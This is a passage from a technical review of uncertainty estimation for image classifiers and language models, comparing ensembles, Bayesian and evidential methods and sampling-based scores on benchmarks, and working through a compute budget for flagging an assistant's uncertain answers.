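Hofman and colleagues ran the first three tests on many methods. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with each method and averaged the results over three runs. Their "far" unfamiliar images were textures and wildlife photographs, and their "near" ones showed objects that resemble ImageNet's classes but do not belong to them. The rejection column below gives accuracy averaged over all rejection rates, and the other two columns give AUROCs.

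| Method | Rejecting errors | Near images | Far images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Same ten networks, range-based score | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| DDU (feature density) | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
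| Monte Carlo dropout, 100 passes | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The ensemble improved on the single network by only 0.008 in rejection and 0.006 in near detection, but by 0.041 on far images. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, produced more than half of the gain on far images but made rejection worse. A hundred dropout passes produced almost no gain on far images. The ensemble took about 25 hours to train, compared with 3 for a single network.

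These figures probably understate what an ensemble can do, because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, where members were trained from scratch, the ensemble raised the near AUROC from 0.872 to 0.901.

The bottom two rows are evidential methods, which try to get epistemic uncertainty from one pass by having the network output an amount of evidence for each class. With K classes and evidence parameters α₁ to α_K, each at least 1, the epistemic score is

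K / (α₁ + … + α_K)

It equals 1 when the network outputs zero evidence and falls as the evidence increases. These methods may have done poorly because a training label gives the correct class but not how much evidence the network should output. Hofman and colleagues think the results support earlier doubts about whether such methods represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

They recommend deep ensembles for people who need good results on every task, and DDU where efficiency matters. The near-image result is a reason to be cautious about DDU. DDU fits a covariance to each class's features, and ImageNet's roughly 1,280 training images per class may be too few to estimate a covariance over 2,048 features. On CIFAR-10, which has ten large classes, DDU beat the single network on all three measures.

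**The measure matters as well as the method.** Gillis and Trappenberg treat the method that produces several predictions and the measure that summarizes them as separate choices. With the same ten trained networks, the range-based score in the table beat mutual information on both near and far images. This score takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, considers every distribution within those ranges, and subtracts the lowest possible entropy from the highest.

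On wildlife photographs, switching from mutual information to the zero-one measure also reversed the ranking of the ensemble and the Laplace approximation. The ensemble led by 0.815 to 0.799 with mutual information but trailed by 0.753 to 0.777 with the zero-one measure. The zero-one measure counts only disagreement about the most likely class, so it is zero whenever the members agree on that class, however much their probabilities differ. For rejecting errors, the choice of measure made little difference to most methods.

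In a CIFAR-10 test of choosing which examples to label, an ensemble that chose its own examples averaged 84.3% accuracy over the labeling rounds. A single network averaged 79.4% with random examples and 81.5% when it chose those with the smallest gap between its top two probabilities. Much of the ensembles' advantage came from better predictions, since they matched that 81.5% even with random examples.

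On a synthetic dataset with five classes, choosing examples by the ensemble's mutual information averaged 78.3%, below the 87.5% that a single network reached with random examples. Choosing by total uncertainty did better, at 85.7%. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are informative. The usual advice to select by epistemic uncertainty therefore needs testing on each new dataset.

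They also used expert votes on microscope images of mouse bone, with three classes and about 15 votes per image. The experts' distribution fell inside the range of ten networks' predictions for only 3% to 5% of the images. Noise in the votes explains some of the misses, but a range that narrow is still a poor guide to where the true probabilities lie.

### Scores for language models

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (June 2026) tests 21 scores on four open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and on DeepSeek-V3 through its interface. The tasks are general knowledge (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). None of the 21 is an ensemble or Bayesian method, so the comparison helps only in choosing among scores from an unmodified model.

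Two scores, Deg and EigV, had the best average rank when the open models answered without writing out their reasoning, followed by the probability of a single answer. Both scores are based on the similarity between each pair of several sampled answers. Deg uses the average similarity, while EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities.

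The average ranks hide large differences between models and tasks, as these AUROCs show.

| Score | Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B, HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer probability | 0.847 | 0.597 | 0.475 |
| P(True) | 0.858 | 0.487 | 0.636 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.753 | 0.814 | 0.471 |
| Deg | 0.757 | 0.836 | 0.483 |

On the same questions, the answer's probability beat Deg by 0.09 for the Qwen model and lost to it by 0.24 for the Llama model. Someone choosing a score from published averages could easily pick the wrong one for their model.

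How well an uncertainty score works also depends on how the model answers. On GSM8K, Deg had an AUROC of 0.46 when the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave only a final number, and 0.88 when it wrote out its reasoning first. The model was almost always wrong without reasoning and right about 70% of the time with it. A test of an uncertainty score should therefore use the prompts and answer format of the real application.

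### When a question has several right answers

Most language-model tests use questions with one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) shows why this makes many scores look better than they are. It defines epistemic uncertainty as KL(p\* ‖ p), the divergence of the model's distribution over answers, p, from the true one, p\*. If only one answer is right, this reduces to −log p(right answer), and entropy has to track it.

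High entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. If the model's distribution is so spread out that no answer has a probability above 0.4, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.4, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log 0.4, or 0.92 nats.

Low entropy makes low epistemic uncertainty likely, because a model with a low average loss cannot often be confidently wrong. Let γ be the smallest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is below some threshold, and L̄ the model's average loss. Then

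share of low-entropy answers that are wrong ≤ L̄ / (−log(1 − γ) × share of answers with low entropy)

For example, suppose the average loss is 0.5 nats, 70% of answers have low entropy and γ is 0.95. Each confident error then has a loss of at least 3 nats, so at most 24% of the low-entropy answers can be wrong.

Both arguments fail when several answers are right. For any prediction p over K answers, no calculation on p alone can distinguish between two cases. In the first, the true distribution equals p, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. In the second, the true distribution puts all its probability on the answer that is least likely under p. p gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least log K.

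An ensemble has the same problem. If two members predict 90/10 and 10/90 and the true probabilities are 50/50, their mutual information is 0.368 nats even though their average prediction is exactly right. If both instead predict 90/10, their mutual information is zero, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0.511 nats.

The ensemble result rules out a guarantee for each question, but the members' disagreement could still track error on average. If the truth were equally likely to be any one of the members' predictions, the expected error of their average would equal the mutual information. So the theory doesn't settle how well real ensembles do.

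To find out, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and counted how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. For a question asking for one essential component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions.

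The table shows how well each score ranked questions by KL(p\* ‖ p), on a scale that is interpreted like AUROC. The ensemble combines Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and the other rows are averages over these three models.

| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Answer probability | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
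| Iterative prompting | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The ensemble fell from 0.85 to little better than guessing on MAQA. Iterative prompting, designed for ambiguous questions, did only slightly better. Instruction-tuned versions of the same models gave similar results. For the most ambiguous questions, several scores ranked cases in the wrong order. This makes sense because when the true distribution over answers is spread out, a spread-out prediction is closer to it than a confident one.

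How much this matters depends on the application. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown language models would converge to Wikipedia's frequencies even with unlimited data. A model that answers "oxygen" 98% of the time and "heat" and "fuel" 1% of the time each has an epistemic uncertainty of about 2.2 nats by this definition, but all three answers are right, so this is not a failure for a user who only wants a correct answer.

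Ensemble disagreement may still be useful when several outcomes are possible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that it predicted reducible loss better than entropy did in the largest public models on ordinary web text, which usually allows many next words. However, their ensembles had more closely related members, and their measure of loss included the members' disagreement, which favors the ensemble. A developer whose users ask for recommendations, diagnoses or summaries should include such questions in the test set and report the results on them separately.

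### Four decisions before choosing a method

1. **Decide what the score will control.** For abstaining on familiar questions, start with total uncertainty. To flag unfamiliar documents, try feature density or a last-layer method. To catch factual errors, collect labeled examples of the model's own errors.
2. **List the available access.** Text alone allows sampling and comparison with other models. Token probabilities add entropy and answer probability. Probes need hidden states, and adapters or gradients need the weights.
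3. **Set separate limits for arithmetic, memory and waiting time.** When Hofman and colleagues generated 20 answers in one batch from a small Gemma model, the time fell from about 66 seconds to 10, although the number of tokens was the same.
4. **Fix the baseline in advance.** A good one is a single model's answer probability or entropy, with temperature scaling and answer length taken into account. The other baseline is to spend the same compute on improving the answers.

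The table lists the resources each method needs beyond those of one ordinary model. M is the number of ensemble members, and K is the number of dropout passes, extra answers or draft models.

| Method | Extra training | Extra passes per query | Extra memory | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy, answer probability | None | None | Negligible | Token probabilities |
| Linear probe | Small classifier on labeled answers | None | Negligible | Hidden states |
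| Epinet or several small heads | Heads only | None | Small | Hidden states, task data |
| Last-layer Laplace | One pass over task data | None | Small with few outputs | Hidden states, output weights, task data |
| Coin flip network | Small network | None, if it uses the model's own features | Small | Hidden states, data to count |
| Semantic entropy, Deg, EigV | None | K answers, plus comparisons | Caches for the extra answers | Text |
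| Answers from other models | None | One or more answers per model | Weights and caches of those models | Text |
| Gradient norm | None | One forward and one backward | Intermediate results | Weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout during training | K − 1 | K − 1 caches | Weights |
| Small draft models | None, or distillation | K small-model passes | K small models and caches | Token probabilities, shared vocabulary |
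| LoRA ensemble | M − 1 fine-tuning runs | M − 1 | Adapters, M − 1 caches | Weights, task data |
| Late-branched ensemble | M − 1 partial runs | M − 1 | M − 1 models and caches | Training checkpoint and data |
| Deep ensemble | M − 1 full runs | M − 1 | M − 1 models and caches | Full training set-up |

The memory figures for dropout and ensembles assume that the passes run at the same time.

### A 70-billion-parameter assistant with 10% to spare

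Suppose a company runs a 70-billion-parameter assistant and can use 10% more compute per query, on average, to decide which answers to check against a search engine. A typical query has a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, and takes 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations. The extra 10% is 2.1 × 10¹³ operations, enough for the model to process 150 more tokens.

| Option | Extra compute on a query | Share of queries it could cover |
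| --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy, answer probability and a linear probe | Under 0.001% | All |
| 100 heads of a million weights each | 0.14% | All |
| Four short answers about one claim | 9% | All |
| One answer from a 7-billion-parameter model | 10% | All |
| One more full answer | 33% | 30% |
| Gradient norm | 300% | 3.3% |
| Ten more full answers | 333% | 3% |
| Four extra LoRA members | 400% | 2.5% |

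The company should start with the top row, because it uses almost none of the allowance. It could train a small classifier on the answer's probability, its highest token entropy and its length, then add the probe only if it improves results on kinds of question missing from the classifier's training data.

Testing an estimate requires many labeled answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* reports AUROCs on HumanEval's 164 problems, mostly with margins of error of 4 to 5 percentage points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reducing it to 1 point would take roughly 3,300 answers with a similar mix of right and wrong. Comparing two scores on the same answers may take fewer.

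Most of the allowance is then still available. Sampling ten more answers for each of the 3% of queries with the highest scores would stay within it, but would only identify false alarms among those queries. Finding errors that received low scores requires a check that covers every query.

Sampling four short answers about one claim would fit the budget. The assistant writes a 30-token question about the most uncertain claim in its answer. It then reads that question after the original prompt, without seeing the answer, and samples four 20-token replies. This takes 140 tokens if the prompt is still cached. The method resembles the one Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, but it checks only one claim and misses errors that the assistant repeats.

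A 7-billion-parameter model from another developer could expose some repeated errors. It would add 14 GB of weights and use the whole allowance, leaving nothing for comparing the answers, so a slightly smaller model would be safer. Hamidieh and colleagues found that a second model less than half the size of the main one helped, but the company would have to use its own labeled answers to test whether a model a tenth of the size also helps.

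The company should also test whether it needs the score. It could use the same 150 tokens to add a short search result to every prompt, which might prevent more errors than flagging would catch.

### Signs that an estimate has failed

An uncertainty score can fail even when the system using it appears to work. One method in the probly benchmark trained ten separate output layers on a shared backbone. On CIFAR-10 it rejected errors slightly better than a single network, at 0.994 against 0.993, but its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.50, no better than guessing. Fitting a linear output layer to fixed features has essentially one best solution, so the ten layers probably ended up almost identical. The disagreement scores are worth checking directly when using this kind of method, because values close to zero on every input mean that the layers are making nearly the same predictions.

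An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs but ranks them in the wrong order. A coding error or failed training could be the cause. Another method in the benchmark, the natural posterior network, scored 0.22 on far images, so it usually gave familiar images the higher uncertainty. Reversing the sign after seeing the test results is unsafe, because the direction may change on other data.

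Another useful test is to train or fine-tune the model on 10% of the data, then on all of it, and compare the scores. Epistemic uncertainty about familiar kinds of input should fall with more data. If the score stays the same, it probably measures sensitivity to noise or ambiguity in the outcomes.

If the share of flagged answers changes after deployment but the error rate doesn't, that suggests the threshold no longer fits, which can happen after any model update. Unflagged answers need checking too, because checking only flagged ones would miss confident errors. If people check 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers and find no mistakes, the error rate among unflagged answers is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If they find several, they can read those answers to learn what kind of errors get low uncertainty scores.
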